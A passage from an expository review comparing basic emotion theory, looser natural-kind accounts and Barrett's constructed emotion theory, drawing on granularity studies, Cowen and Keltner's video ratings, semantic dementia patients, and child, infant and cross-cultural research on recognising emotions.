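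The two sides can interpret the same animal research differently. A rat that detects a distant predator becomes watchful. It freezes when the predator comes nearer, and may jump, flee or attack when the predator strikes. Barrett infers that a brain circuit for freezing is not a circuit for fear, since fear goes with several behaviours and each of them can occur for other reasons. But a basic emotion theorist could say that the rat has one defence system that selects among several responses according to the predator's distance. To choose between these interpretations, we would need to know whether the selection is controlled by something that is common to all the responses and absent from other states.

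### Families and looser kinds

Basic emotion theorists have always allowed for variation among instances of anger. Ekman describes each basic emotion as a family of related states that share an evolved theme and vary with learning, temperament and the occasion. He and Wallace Friesen catalogued more than 60 angry expressions. All of them have brows that are lowered and drawn together, a raised upper eyelid and a tightened muscle in the lips, but other features vary, such as whether the mouth is open or shut.

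So variation alone is not evidence against Ekman. However, he claims that the theme is present in every instance of the emotion and that the boundaries between families are not fuzzy. Constructionists like Barrett accept neither claim. They think an angry person can have almost any facial expression, including a smile.

Scarantino and Griffiths defend basic emotions differently. They accept that no bodily or facial response occurs in every case of anger and only in anger, and that the responses correlate weakly with one another, but they object to Barrett's standard for a natural kind. Biologists make useful generalisations about wolves although wolves vary, and ecologists do the same with tropical rainforests. Rainforests tend to have many species, a closed canopy and poor soil, but none of these features is essential, and some forests are borderline cases. The category is useful because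 climate and ecological processes cause the features to occur together often enough to support predictions.

They propose that basic anger and basic fear are kinds of this looser sort, and that each covers only some of what English speakers call "anger" or "fear". The fear caused by a sudden loss of support is a good candidate for basic fear, because it starts quickly and automatically and has a recognisable expression and bodily response. The fear that leads someone to buy bonds may have none of these features. Short-term memory is a comparable case, since psychologists can study it as a system with its own properties without expecting everything called memory to share them.

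Barrett anticipated the complaint that her standard is too strict. She replied that if it is, then emotions are by definition not natural kinds, and nobody should have assumed they were. This reply works against theorists who want firm boundaries, but not against Scarantino and Griffiths, who have given them up. They would still accept some findings as evidence against their version, for example that episodes with many of the marks of basic anger have little in common in the brain.

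The looser version is more plausible than Ekman's, but it is also weaker. It could be right even if most everyday uses of "anger" don't refer to a discrete state. Recent claims about the body are similarly narrow. Van Heijst and colleagues report that studies have found no specific pattern of involuntary bodily activity for anger as a whole, but have found some for subtypes such as anger in self-defence.

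### Constructed emotion

Barrett's alternative has changed considerably since 2006. At first she proposed that an emotion occurs when a person uses a concept such as "anger" to categorise their core affect. She later developed this idea into the broader theory of constructed emotion. Barrett and Lida's *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields* starts from the brain's task of keeping the body supplied with energy in a world it can only partly predict. To do this, the brain uses past episodes that resemble the present one in some relevant way to prepare actions and bodily changes and to predict the sensations that will follow. It then corrects these predictions as sensory signals arrive.

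On this account, the woman's racing heart gets its emotional meaning only from the past experiences her brain draws on. If she stood up to a bully in those experiences, her brain prepares her to answer back and the racing heart becomes part of an episode of anger, but if she was about to lose something, it becomes part of fear. Barrett and Lida think that preparation for action gives rise to the experience, which reverses the usual idea that we feel something and then act on it.

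Instances of anger therefore serve similar functions for the person but can differ physically. A dandelion can similarly be food, a weed or a flower, depending on whether someone wants a salad, a tidy lawn or a bouquet. An angry person may shout, cry, freeze or laugh, and according to the theory, heart rate and blood pressure should vary with the action. Even the pattern of brain activity can differ. This variation depends on the situation and the person's past, so researchers can in principle predict and test it.

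Barrett's theory, like most that use valence and arousal, does not reduce emotions to them, and *Navigating the Science of Emotion* (2016) denies that any modern constructionist theory does. In the current version of her theory, valence and arousal are summaries that the brain computes while it makes sense of what is happening, not the raw material of emotion. A constructionist can therefore expect emotions to differ in many ways besides valence and still deny that these differences sort them into a few fixed types.

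The theory does not make clear what the instances of an emotion category have in common. Barrett and Lida give several possible goals for an instance of anger, including removing an obstacle, punishing someone, winning a competition, feeling part of a group and avoiding harm by looking powerful. People also pursue most of these goals without anger. If nothing else unites the instances, they may share only the word and what a culture teaches about when to use it. Barrett and Lida might accept this for anger in general, because they hold that people form each category afresh for a particular situation. But researchers would then need a way to predict which episodes a person will experience as anger.

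Van Heijst and colleagues tried to reconcile the two theories by suggesting that basic emotion theory explains emotions, meaning bodily states, while constructed emotion theory explains feelings. Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, replied that this misrepresents their theory and that the two are irreconcilable. *Beyond Right and Wrong Fostering Connection in Emotion Theory Debates* (2025) answered that the theories can still complement each other because they focus on different questions. That may be so, but the proposed division does not settle whether anger is a discrete state. Basic emotion theorists expect the bodily state to have its own signature, while constructionists doubt that either the bodily state or the feeling has one.

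### Four tests

We can compare the theories by separating four things that a discrete state should have:

- Consistency: instances of the emotion share certain marks.
- Specificity: other emotions lack those marks, or at least that combination of them.
- A boundary: instances do not shade evenly into those of neighbouring emotions.
- Independence from the analyst's labels: the grouping appears even if nobody sorts the instances by emotion word beforehand.

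A mark can be consistent without being specific. If hearts race in 90 per cent of frightening episodes and 90 per cent of infuriating ones, a racing heart is a consistent mark of fear but does not help distinguish it from anger. A rare expression that only frightened people make would be specific but not consistent. Smiling is neither a consistent nor a specific mark of happiness, since people are often happy without smiling and also smile when they are embarrassed or deferring to someone.

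Sharp judgements of emotion in faces may reflect sharp differences between the emotions themselves or sharp categories in the minds of the judges. Ekman cites an experiment by Nancy Etcoff in which people judging faces rarely confused emotions near the boundaries between them, and he takes this as strong support for separate emotions. But the judges could have imposed those boundaries, just as people see bands of colour in a rainbow even though the wavelength of light changes smoothly.

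The same difficulty affects independence from labels. Children learn "anger" and "fear" early and adults use them easily, much as they use "chair" more readily than "furniture" or "armchair". Scarantino and Griffiths warn that this reflects how people categorise, not what the items have in common. An analyst who supplies no emotion words may still recover them from participants, who learned them as children.

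None of the four tests requires an emotion to be innate. Ekman points out that someone could accept that emotions are separate and still hold that people learn them. Scarantino and Griffiths note that feudal economies could be a natural kind for sociologists even though humans created them. So evidence that culture shapes anger doesn't by itself show that anger isn't discrete.

The three positions lead to different expectations:

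| Test | Ekman's families | Scarantino and Griffiths's looser kinds | Constructed emotion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | A theme runs through every instance | Many marks often occur together, but none is essential | Instances share a function in a situation, while physical marks vary |
| Specificity | The theme is unique to the family | The combination is distinctive, though single marks need not be | The same physical marks occur in many emotions |
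| Boundary | Sharp | Borderline cases are normal | Depends on the concepts the person uses |
| Independence from labels | Researchers discover the families | Researchers discover the kinds, which may cover only part of "anger" | No fixed set of groups is waiting to be found |

### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows why two popular kinds of evidence do not settle the matter. Suppose that each emotional episode has a score for valence and a score for a second trait, and that the typical instances of four emotions are at these points:

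| Emotion | Valence | Second trait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fear | −3 | +1 |
| Anger | −3 | −1 |
| Joy | +3 | +1 |
| Contentment | +3 | −1 |

The second trait is invented and is not arousal, on which anger would score high. Both columns average zero, so the variance between categories is 3² = 9 for valence and 1² = 1 for the second trait. Valence therefore accounts for 90 per cent of the variance between categories, but fear and anger have the same valence.

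Real episodes would scatter around these points. Suppose that they follow a bell curve in each direction, with the same standard deviation for every emotion. The best way to tell fear from anger is then to check whether the second score is above or below zero. Each emotion's typical point is 1 unit from that dividing line, so the proportion of correct answers depends on how many standard deviations fit into 1 unit. The typical points are 3 units from the line that divides positive from negative emotions.

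| | Spread of 0.3 | Spread of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fear told from anger (chance 50%) | 99.96% | 69% |
| Positive told from negative (chance 50%) | Almost 100% | 93% |
| All four emotions told apart (chance 25%) | Over 99.9% | 65% |
| Episodes halfway between fear and anger, compared with at either typical point | Under 1% as common | About 10% more common |
| Valence's share of the total variance, scatter included | 89% | 72% |

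With a spread of 0.3, fear and anger form two tight groups with almost nothing between them. A classifier would confuse them about once in 2,300 episodes, and an analyst who plotted the points without labels would see four separate groups. Yet valence accounts for nearly all the variance, and its share of the total is larger here than in the blurred case, so a high share does not show that finer categories are absent. The share also depends on the units of measurement. Doubling every score on the second trait would cut valence's share of the variance between categories from 90 to 69 per cent, without making fear and anger any easier or harder to tell apart.

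With a spread of 2, a classifier still tells fear from anger 69 per cent of the time. But the episodes form a single cluster that is densest midway between the two emotions, with no boundary where fear stops and anger begins. The classifier performs well above chance because someone labelled its examples beforehand and because fear scores a little higher on average. Above-chance classification therefore does not show that the categories are discrete. Even positive and negative states overlap somewhat at this spread, since neutral episodes are about 64 per cent as common as typically positive or negative ones.

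Large samples can make the blurred case look sharper than it is. With 100 episodes of each emotion, the average scores of fear and anger on the second trait would differ by about 2, with a standard error of only 0.28. That difference is statistically reliable, but nearly a third of individual episodes would still be on the wrong side of the line. This is one reason to be careful with studies that induce different emotions and compare the average effects. Lench, Flores and Bench (2011) claimed that a meta-analysis of such studies supported natural kinds. *The Hundred-Year Emotion War* (Lindquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2013) disputed the claim. A frightening film and an infuriating one could well have different average effects whether fear and anger are separate groups or neighbouring parts of one cloud.

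## How finely people separate their own feelings

Average effects also reveal little about individual viewers. Suppose half of an audience rates fear and anger separately, while the other half marks both whenever a film feels unpleasant. The first half alone could produce a clear average difference between a frightening film and an infuriating one. To find out who separates the two feelings, researchers need many ratings from each person.

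Emotional granularity is how much a person's reports distinguish between feelings of the same valence. Someone with low granularity uses "angry", "sad" and "afraid" almost interchangeably to mean that they feel bad, while someone with high granularity often reports one without the others. Barrett first described these differences in 1995 and introduced the term in 2004. Many researchers call the same thing emotion differentiation.

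### From daily ratings to a number

Most studies of granularity use experience sampling, in which people answer the same questions about their current feelings several times a day, for days or weeks. According to *Emotional Nuance*, one advantage of this method is that it records feelings as they arise in daily life. The analyst then checks whether one person's ratings of similar feelings rise and fall together.

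Suppose that Nadia and Owen rate their anger, sadness and fear from 0 to 6 on five evenings:

| Evening | Nadia: anger | Nadia: sadness | Nadia: fear | Owen: anger | Owen: sadness | Owen: fear | Total for each person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
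| 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

Their totals match every evening, so they feel equally bad overall. But Nadia is mainly angry on the third evening and mainly sad on the fourth, while Owen's three ratings rise together. Nadia's correlations are −0.35 between anger and sadness, 0.32 between sadness and fear, and 0.50 between anger and fear, which average 0.16. Owen's are 0.90, 0.68 and 0.93, which average 0.84.

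Many studies instead use an intraclass correlation, (*B* − *W*)/*B*. *B* is the variance of the evening averages multiplied by the number of words, and *W* is the variance that remains after the analyst removes the differences between evenings and between words. *B* is 7.5 for both people, while *W* is 4.5 for Nadia and 0.5 for Owen, so Nadia's coefficient is 0.40 and Owen's is 0.93. *Executive Functions and Emotional Granularity* rescales this coefficient and then inverts it, so that a higher score means finer separation.

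This version of the coefficient also depends on the length of the word list. If every pair of words correlates at 0.52 and the ratings have equal spread, the coefficient is about 0.76 with three words and 0.92 with ten, although the person separates each pair equally well in both cases.

Neither measure shows directly whether someone can tell feelings apart. If Owen's bad evenings all come from arguments with his partner that leave him angry, sad and afraid at once, he may know which feeling is which and still get the same score as someone who doesn't. By contrast, a person who presses keys at random will produce ratings that hardly correlate, and so will appear to separate feelings very finely.

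### The founding studies

Anxious and depressed moods are both unpleasant but differ in arousal. In *Valence Focus and Arousal Focus* (1995), Barrett, then publishing as Feldman, found that some people reported one of these moods whenever they reported the other. For other people, the two were weakly related or unrelated. She described the first group as high in valence focus, meaning that their reports mostly reflect how pleasant or unpleasant they feel. Arousal focus is how much a person's reports reflect how activated they feel.

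Barrett (1998), in *Discrete Emotions or Dimensions?*, extended this to emotions that many theorists regard as discrete. She asked 56 students to rate 88 words three times a day for 90 days and combined some of the words into scales for sadness, fear, hostility and guilt. For each student, she averaged the correlations among the four scales. The averages ran from 0.16 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.52, so Nadia and Owen are near the two ends of the real range. The mean correlation between two positive scales, happiness and enthusiasm, was 0.77.

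A correlation of 0.52 means that two scales share about 27 per cent of their variance. The typical student was therefore reporting more than good or bad, although some of the remaining variance must be error. Arousal could explain part of the separation, since fear is more activated than sadness. Students with higher arousal focus had lower correlations among their negative emotions (*r* = −0.55 by one of Barrett's two measures, but only −0.22 by the other). Valence focus had the opposite relation (0.52 and 0.71). That is partly arithmetic, because a student whose negative ratings all move together will almost inevitably have a large valence factor. Barrett got similar results after calculating valence focus from even days and the correlations from odd days, which shows that the pattern is stable but doesn't make valence focus independent of the correlations.

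Barrett thought that discrete theories might suit some people and dimensional theories others. She also acknowledged that a high correlation could mean either that a student felt several emotions together or that the student did not distinguish them. The same ambiguity applies to the woman whose manager criticised her, and collecting ratings over ninety days instead of a single afternoon does not remove it.

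### Feelings or words

People might also differ in granularity only because they understand the words differently. If Owen thinks "afraid" and "sad" mean much the same, he will give them similar ratings whatever he feels. Barrett (2004), in *Feelings or Words?*, tested this in samples of 53, 118 and 85 students. The students rated their feelings over several weeks and separately judged how similar emotion words were in meaning. From the similarity judgments, she calculated how much weight each student gave to valence and arousal when judging the words.

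In the first two studies, the weight students gave to valence when comparing words was weakly correlated, if at all, with their valence focus when reporting feelings (0.03 to 0.24). The correlations for arousal were higher, from 0.36 to 0.47, so differences in how people understand words seem to explain part of arousal focus. In the third study, how people understood words was related to both valence focus and arousal focus.

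The weak results for valence may be partly due to imprecise measurement. In the first study, students' valence weights before and after the 60 days of reporting correlated at only 0.51. Correcting for this imprecision, and for the imperfect agreement between two measures of valence focus, raises the correlations from 0.15–0.24 to about 0.24–0.38. Even then, most of the variation in valence focus would have to come from something other than word meanings as this task measures them.

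Another result supports this. The students gave more weight to arousal than to valence when they compared words, but their reports of their own feelings reflected valence more than arousal. If the reports merely reproduced word meanings, arousal should have outweighed valence in both tasks.

But valence focus was not very consistent across settings. In the second study, students also rated their reactions to 16 photographs, and their valence focus in those ratings correlated at only 0.29 with their valence focus in daily life. Sixteen photographs give an unstable estimate, so the true relation may be stronger. Granularity may also depend on the situation and not just the person.

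### Granularity and wellbeing

Hoemann, Barrett and Quigley (2021), in *Emotional Granularity Increases With Intensive Ambulatory Assessment*, describe granularity as a skill associated with better mental health. This is plausible, since the woman in the earlier example will probably find it easier to decide what to do if she knows she is angry and not just upset. The complication in their title is that granularity tends to increase while researchers are measuring it. Some of Barrett's students in 1998 had said the study made them more aware of their emotions, though none thought it had changed how they labelled those emotions.

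To show that granularity itself matters, researchers also have to account for average mood. Someone who answers 0 to nearly every negative word gives little evidence of whether she can separate them, so her score depends on a few bad days. On a scale from 0 to 6, the variance can reach 9 when ratings average 3, but only about 1.7 when they average 0.3. Average mood therefore limits the variation available for calculating granularity, and it also predicts depression and life satisfaction.

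Dejonckheere, Mestdagh and colleagues (2019) examined this problem for many measures of how feelings vary over time in *Complex affect dynamics add limited information to the prediction of psychological well-being*. According to Dejonckheere's summary, *Can we beat the mean?*, the measures overlapped considerably, and the more complex ones improved predictions of wellbeing very little once the researchers accounted for average positive and negative emotion. This is a serious concern for granularity, which researchers calculate from the same kind of ratings.

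Lapate and Heller, in *Context matters for affective chronometry*, replied that the context in which researchers measure a response matters. They cited brain research in which the duration of activity in the striatum, a region involved in reward, predicted lower depression and higher wellbeing, while its average level did not. This finding supports measuring the time course of a response to a known event. It offers weaker support for granularity scores from daily life, where researchers usually don't know what the person was responding to.

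Using a depression questionnaire as the outcome also favours average mood, because the questionnaire largely measures how bad people feel. Whether someone is angry or afraid should help more in predicting whether she confronts her manager or avoids him. Even if granularity predicted nothing, people who report anger without fear might still be reporting a real difference.

It is also unclear what sort of ability granularity is. *Executive Functions and Emotional Granularity* found no evidence that people with better executive functions, such as the ability to hold information in mind and control attention, separate their emotions more finely. Barrett once thought of granularity mainly as skill in labelling feelings, but she now thinks that people with high granularity construct more specific emotions in the first place. On her current view, Owen would not have three well-separated feelings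 that he fails to name.

### Twenty-seven kinds of reaction to short videos

Experience sampling records only the feelings that arise in people's daily lives, and few students will feel awe, horror and nostalgia in the same month. In 2017, Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner used a much wider range of material: 2,185 videos, mostly about five seconds long, of births, weddings, accidents, animals, warfare and other subjects. The 853 participants, all English speakers in the United States, each watched about 30. One group picked from 34 emotion categories and could choose several for the same video. Another rated 14 general qualities of their experience, including valence, arousal and safety, on nine-point scales. A third described their reactions freely, using words from a database of 600.

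Cowen and Keltner wanted to know how many of the 34 categories people used in reliably different ways. They split the category ratings of each video into two halves from different viewers and applied canonical correlation analysis. This method finds the weighted combination of categories in one half that best matches a weighted combination in the other, then the next best match that is unrelated to the first, and so on. The number of dimensions is the number of matches too close to be due to chance.

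This procedure can detect differences that principal component analysis would miss. Suppose that "awe" is unrelated to the other 33 categories. After the usual rescaling, it contributes one unit of variance, as a column of random numbers would, and a common rule discards any component of one unit or less. But if both halves of the viewers choose "awe" for the same videos, they must be using it for something that the other words don't capture. The split-half method counts that difference even if it explains little of the total variance.

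Cowen and Keltner (2018) report in *Clarifying the Conceptualization, Dimensionality, and Structure of Emotion* that the method found at least 27 dimensions. These include anger, anxiety, fear, horror, disgust and sadness, so the method distinguished among unpleasant reactions as well as pleasant ones. Guilt is missing, perhaps because five-second videos of strangers rarely make viewers feel guilty.

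Many of the videos evoked blends of emotions. The ratings changed gradually from one category to another, for example between fear and disgust, so the videos did not form 27 separate groups. Cowen and Keltner therefore reject both the idea that emotions fall into a few separate categories and the idea that two dimensions can describe them.

Cowen and Keltner also tested how well each kind of rating predicted the other. The 34 categories captured most of the reliable information in the 14 scales, but the scales left much of the information in the categories unexplained. In *Mapping the passions*, Cowen (2019) estimates that valence and arousal capture no more than 30 per cent of the variation in the experiences people reliably report. Two components captured 45.8 per cent of the variance in Russell's mood ratings, but the two figures measure different things, and Cowen and Keltner's list included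 reactions as different as craving, nostalgia and awkwardness.

This is strong evidence that valence and arousal do not completely describe what people report, but weaker evidence that the categories are more basic. Any fine classification tends to predict a coarse quantity better than the reverse. For example, an animal's species predicts its weight better than its weight predicts its species, but that does not mean weight derives from species names. Here, "disgust" already implies "unpleasant", and 34 answers can carry more information than 14.

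### Semantic space theory

The video study treats the number of emotions and the boundaries between them as separate questions. Cowen and Keltner (2021) built a general approach on this separation in *Semantic Space Theory*. They map emotional reports or behaviour in a "semantic space" and ask how many dimensions the map needs, how the instances are distributed on it, and whether emotion categories or general qualities such as valence describe it best.

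Basic emotion theory usually describes emotions as a few separate categories, and the circumplex describes them with two continuous dimensions. Cowen and Keltner propose many dimensions, best described by categories, with continuous variation between them. Their results for the videos therefore suggest that people's reports can reliably distinguish fear from disgust without passing the boundary test for a discrete state.

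The number of emotions found depends on the material and on the answers that people can give, so 27 is not a count of human emotions. Cowen's dissertation reports 24 varieties in 2,032 brief vocal sounds, 28 in 1,500 expressions of the face and body, 13 in 2,168 pieces of music and 12 in 2,519 samples of speech. The theory also has commercial backing from Hume AI, which sells software for analysing speech and includes Cowen's papers in its published research.

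### Disputes over the video study

In a 2018 commentary, Barrett and three colleagues objected that participants had answered yes or no to 34 emotion words the researchers had chosen beforehand. In their view, the analysis showed how well the ratings fitted those words, not whether emotion categories exist. They recommended continuous ratings and a more conventional way of choosing components.

Cowen and Keltner replied that canonical correlation analysis does not specify the dimensions in advance, and that conventional factor analysis ignores how reliably people use each word. They are right that the number of dimensions could have been low. If viewers had used "fear", "horror" and "anxiety" interchangeably, the three words would have formed a single dimension. But a list of 34 words cannot yield more than 34 dimensions, or reveal a distinction that none of the words expresses. The free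 descriptions are a partial check on whether the list missed any distinctions, though they also consist of words.

Agreement between viewers may also reflect what is in the videos. If people sorted the same videos by whether they showed a wedding, a volcano or a spider, the split-half method would find several very reliable dimensions, none of which would be an emotion. Someone who picks "fear" for a video of a spider may be afraid, or may recognise it as something that frightens people. Ratings of valence have the same weakness, so this problem does not favour either categories or scales.

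*Dimensional space of human emotions* used a broad set of rating scales to compare emotions in response to written stories, videos and events in people's own lives. The correlations among scales followed much the same pattern in all three, with agreement between 0.91 and 0.95, so videos are probably a reasonable guide to how people report emotions elsewhere. The study also found that a small number of dimensions, including valence and arousal, captured the pattern, and that emotions formed gradients rather than separate clusters. The gradients are consistent with Cowen and Keltner's findings, but Cowen and Keltner argue for more dimensions.

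That disagreement is partly about what a dimension is for. Analysts who want a compact summary will keep the few components that explain most of the variance, while those who want to know whether awe differs from joy will keep every difference that new raters can reproduce. The worked example of fear and anger showed that a difference can explain little variance and still be completely reliable, so finding a few large components does not rule out many small ones.

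The commentary's point about averaging is harder to answer. Cowen and Keltner analysed the average ratings for each video, although people differ in how many emotions they distinguish. If one viewer separates only fear from everything else unpleasant, another only disgust, and a third only sadness, their average ratings could distinguish all three emotions, although no single viewer did. A viewer who sees 30 videos also provides far too little data to establish 27 dimensions for that viewer alone. The map is therefore good evidence of which emotions English speakers can distinguish collectively, but Barrett's range from 0.16 to 0.89 suggests that some of them distinguish far fewer individually.

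Both camps still rely on self-report. *Synthetic Emotions and the Illusion of Measurement* (2025) argues that people who answer self-report questions draw on general knowledge about themselves and on ideas of how they ought to feel. This applies most clearly to items like "I often feel sad". Asking about the present moment reduces reliance on memory, but people still have to choose among words they learned from others.

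Bowling (2020), in *Claims of categorical primacy for musical affect are confounded by using language*, used this to challenge Cowen's later study of music. American and Chinese listeners had agreed more closely when they chose categories such as "joyful" than when they rated valence, arousal and other general qualities. Cowen and colleagues took this as evidence that people derive valence and arousal from categories. Bowling replied that people spend their lives learning to use words like "happy" and "sad" consistently, but get almost no practice in rating how stimulated or dominant they feel. Listeners could therefore agree more closely on categories even if feelings themselves had no categorical structure.

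Practice can explain why American listeners agree among themselves, and why Chinese listeners do too. It explains less clearly why two groups that learned different vocabularies agree with each other, unless the words correspond to something both groups hear or feel in the music. For example, they might share ideas about which music suits a funeral or a celebration. Bowling's objection weakens the claim that categories come before valence, but some similarity between the two groups' categories still needs an explanation.

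## What remains when emotion words differ or are missing

People who share a language may agree about emotions because they share the words for them. Psychologists have therefore studied people who have lost the meanings of emotion words, children who have not yet learned them, and speakers of languages that divide emotions differently. Most of this research tests how people interpret faces rather than what they feel, and someone who cannot recognise anger in a photograph may still get angry.

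### Faces without word meanings

Semantic dementia gradually destroys a person's knowledge of what words and things mean, but in its early stages it largely spares vision and reasoning. In *Emotion Perception, but not Affect Perception, Is Impaired With Semantic Memory Loss*, Lindquist, Gendron and colleagues (2014) tested three patients with the disease (EG, FZ and CP). They asked each patient to sort photographs of people scowling, pouting, smiling, wrinkling their noses, opening their eyes wide or looking neutral into whatever piles seemed meaningful. Forty-four healthy older adults did the same task. In later tasks, patients had six places to put the faces, marked with numbers, emotion words, or photographs of one woman making each expression.

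| | EG | FZ | CP | Healthy adults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Piles in the free sort | 3 | 4 | 4 | 7.8 on average |
| The patient's names for them | "happy", "nothing", "rough" | "happy", "normal", "sad" and one whose name kept changing | "funny/happy", "regular", "not up", "really not up at all" | |
| Confusions among negative faces, free sort | 47% | 44% | 36% | 22% |
| The same, with numbers | | 33% | 34% | |
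| The same, with emotion words | | 28% | 31% | |
| The same, with example faces | 0% | 19% | 17% | |

The percentages are shares of all the faces in the stack. EG's piles correspond almost exactly to pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. FZ and CP each made two unpleasant piles, though CP began with one and split it only after the researchers told her she could check her work. The patients hardly ever put a negative face among the smiles. All but two of the healthy adults made at least six piles.

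The free-sort error rates add little to this, because the number of piles largely determines them. Anyone who puts all four negative expressions in one pile has a 50 per cent error rate, and anyone who uses two piles for them cannot get below 33 per cent. CP's sort was within one face of that minimum. The healthy adults had enough piles for a perfect sort but still misplaced about a third of the negative faces.

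The later tasks are more informative. Given six numbered places, FZ used only five, and CP asked why the researchers wanted so many piles. CP also spread the wrinkled-nose faces over three piles, though she had earlier kept them together. The patients made only slightly fewer errors with emotion words than with numbers, and CP asked, "What is anger?" Example faces helped much more, and EG matched every photograph correctly. So the patients could see much of the difference between a scowl and a pout, but they seem to no longer know what it means.

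Lindquist and colleagues conclude that people need concepts of particular emotions to perceive anger or fear in a face, but not to perceive valence. However, happiness was the only positive emotion in the stack, so a patient who recognised smiles and blank faces and lumped everything else together would make the same piles as one who perceived pleasantness. Smiles are also easy to recognise. In *Discrete Neural Correlates for the Recognition of Negative Emotions*, both patients and healthy people scored above 90 per cent for happiness. Patients with semantic dementia averaged 60 per cent for anger and 52 per cent for disgust, compared with 83 and 86 per cent among healthy people.

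Valence perception looks less well preserved in a larger sample tested on a wider range of emotions. *When affect overlaps with concept* tested 16 patients and 20 healthy people on ten expressions, including embarrassment. The patients were more likely than the healthy people to mistake an emotion for one of a different valence, and those who knew less about emotion concepts made more of these mistakes. The location of the damage may matter too. In *A tale of two hemispheres*, ten patients with mainly right-sided damage had more trouble recognising happiness and anger than twelve with mainly left-sided damage. All three of Lindquist's patients had left-sided damage, so we cannot assume from their results that semantic dementia generally spares valence perception.

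Souter, Lindquist and Jefferies (2021), in *Impaired emotion perception and categorization in semantic aphasia*, gave the sorting tasks to seven people whose strokes had made word meanings hard to retrieve without destroying them. These patients also confused negative faces with one another, and several put an unusually large number of neutral faces in negative piles. But emotion words raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points, compared with 10 points for 33 healthy people. Emotion words therefore seem to help mainly people who still know what they mean, as we would expect if interpreting a face draws on that knowledge.

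However, a person's loss of a concept is evidence about that person rather than about the things the concept describes. As semantic dementia progresses, patients lose the difference between lions and tigers first, then between cats and dogs, and later between animals and plants. Rogers, Graham and Patterson (2015), in *Semantic impairment disrupts perception, memory, and naming*, found a similar pattern with colour. Patients perceived and remembered red, green and blue normally but had trouble with the colours in between, although they could still see subtle differences between shades. Lions and tigers remain different species even when a patient can't tell them apart. Similarly, the patients' piles are good evidence that recognising anger takes learned knowledge, but they don't show whether anger is a discrete state in the person who is scowling.

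### Children's first categories

Children appear to acquire these distinctions in roughly the reverse of the order in which the patients lose them. Sherri Widen and James Russell propose that a child begins with two broad categories, feeling good and feeling bad, and gradually divides each. A two-year-old, for example, may call every unpleasant face "sad". *Differentiation in preschooler’s categories of emotion* reports their two studies testing this proposal, one with 68 children aged two and three and the other with 80 aged two and a half to five. The children named the emotion in a face or in a story about an emotion's cause and consequences, and both tasks gave the predicted pattern. According to *Let’s Talk About Emotions*, children in such studies use "happy", "angry" and "sad" early and apply them too widely, while they use "fear", "surprise" and "disgust" later and more narrowly.

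Even the good–bad division takes time to appear in children's naming. In *The developmental course of children's free-labeling responses to facial expressions*, Widen (1999) asked 160 children aged two to five to name six expressions and six animals. The two-year-olds could name five of the animals, so the task was not too hard for them, but they named each expression correctly less than 30 per cent of the time. When they were wrong, they used emotion words of any valence. Only the older children's mistakes tended to have the right valence, and even the five-year-olds almost never named disgust correctly.

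A child who knows two emotion words can show at most two categories in a naming task, so tasks without words are a fairer test. Woodard, Zettersten and Pollak (2021), in *The representation of emotion knowledge across development*, had 106 children aged three to six and 40 adults arrange faces in space according to how they were related. The children's arrangements shared much with the adults', and the differences narrowed gradually as children changed the weight they gave to several features, valence above all. Matthews, Thierry and Mondloch (2022), in *Recognizing, Discriminating, and Labeling Emotional Expressions in a Free-Sorting Task*, used 20 negative faces, so anyone who perceived only valence would have made a single pile. Children aged five to ten confused the expressions more at younger ages but made about as many piles as adults did, so by five, children see more than valence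 in a face, regardless of which emotions they can name.

The meanings of emotion words keep changing for much longer. One group of psychologists asked people aged 6 to 25 to rate how similar each pair of words was in a set of ten emotion words, and analysed the answers of the 92 who understood all ten. With age, people gave less weight to valence (standardised coefficient −0.38) and more to arousal (0.44). General vocabulary statistically accounted for part of the increase in the weight given to arousal, but reasoning ability and performance on a similar task with circles that varied in size and shading did not.

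This finding fits the idea that language helps people form finer concepts of emotion, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers compared people of different ages instead of following the same people over time, and the result for vocabulary disappeared when they included people who only partly understood the words. The change they found is also much coarser than learning to distinguish discrete emotions. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and activated, so adding arousal to valence does little to help a child tell them apart.

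### Infants who separate faces before grouping them

If valence comes first, infants should treat unpleasant faces as alike before they can tell them apart. Ruba, Meltzoff and Repacholi (2020) tested this in *Superordinate Categorization of Negative Facial Expressions in Infancy*. In their first experiment, 48 infants aged 14 months and 48 aged 18 months repeatedly saw three people making two negative expressions, such as disgust and sadness, until they lost interest. The researchers then showed them a third negative expression, such as anger, and a smile. Infants who had formed a category of negative faces should have found the new negative expression familiar and looked longer at the smile.

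The infants did not show this pattern. In further experiments, the researchers paired each face with a made-up word, "toma". Infants then formed the broad category after seeing disgust and sadness, but not after seeing anger and sadness. So infants this age seem to need a word to form even the broad category, and the word is not always enough.

Much younger infants can tell negative facial expressions apart. Ruba and colleagues review experiments in which infants of about seven months distinguished angry faces from sad, frightened and disgusted ones. *Developmental and Individual Differences in the Neural Processing of Dynamic Expressions* reports that eight-month-olds' brains responded differently to expressions of pain and anger. Comparisons of happiness with fear, as in *Pre-verbal infants perceive emotional facial expressions categorically* (2019), cannot show whether infants distinguish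 valence before specific emotions, because happiness and fear also differ in valence.

Constructionists reply that the infants are responding to furrowed brows or visible teeth and need not understand anything about anger. This is reasonable, since an infant could tell scowls from pouts by appearance alone, as she tells stripes from spots. But the same argument weakens the evidence against early valence. If looking time reflects the appearance of faces, an infant who does not group scowls with pouts may still understand that both are negative. By 12 months, infants approach an unfamiliar object if an adult looks at it happily and tend to avoid it if the adult looks disgusted, angry or afraid. They may well separate faces by appearance first and only later by meaning, with valence among the first meanings they learn.

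### Faces across cultures

Ekman's argument that some expressions are universal relied heavily on research in Papua New Guinea. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* recounts that he asked members of a group without writing to show how they would look in situations such as the death of their child. Americans identified these expressions with high accuracy, and the New Guineans reliably identified expressions that Americans had posed. In the best-known recognition test, published in 1971, Ekman and Wallace Friesen told adults a short story and asked which of three photographs fitted it. Many other studies have shown people a face and asked them to pick from about six emotion words. Both methods are forced-choice tasks, in which people must choose from the experimenter's options.

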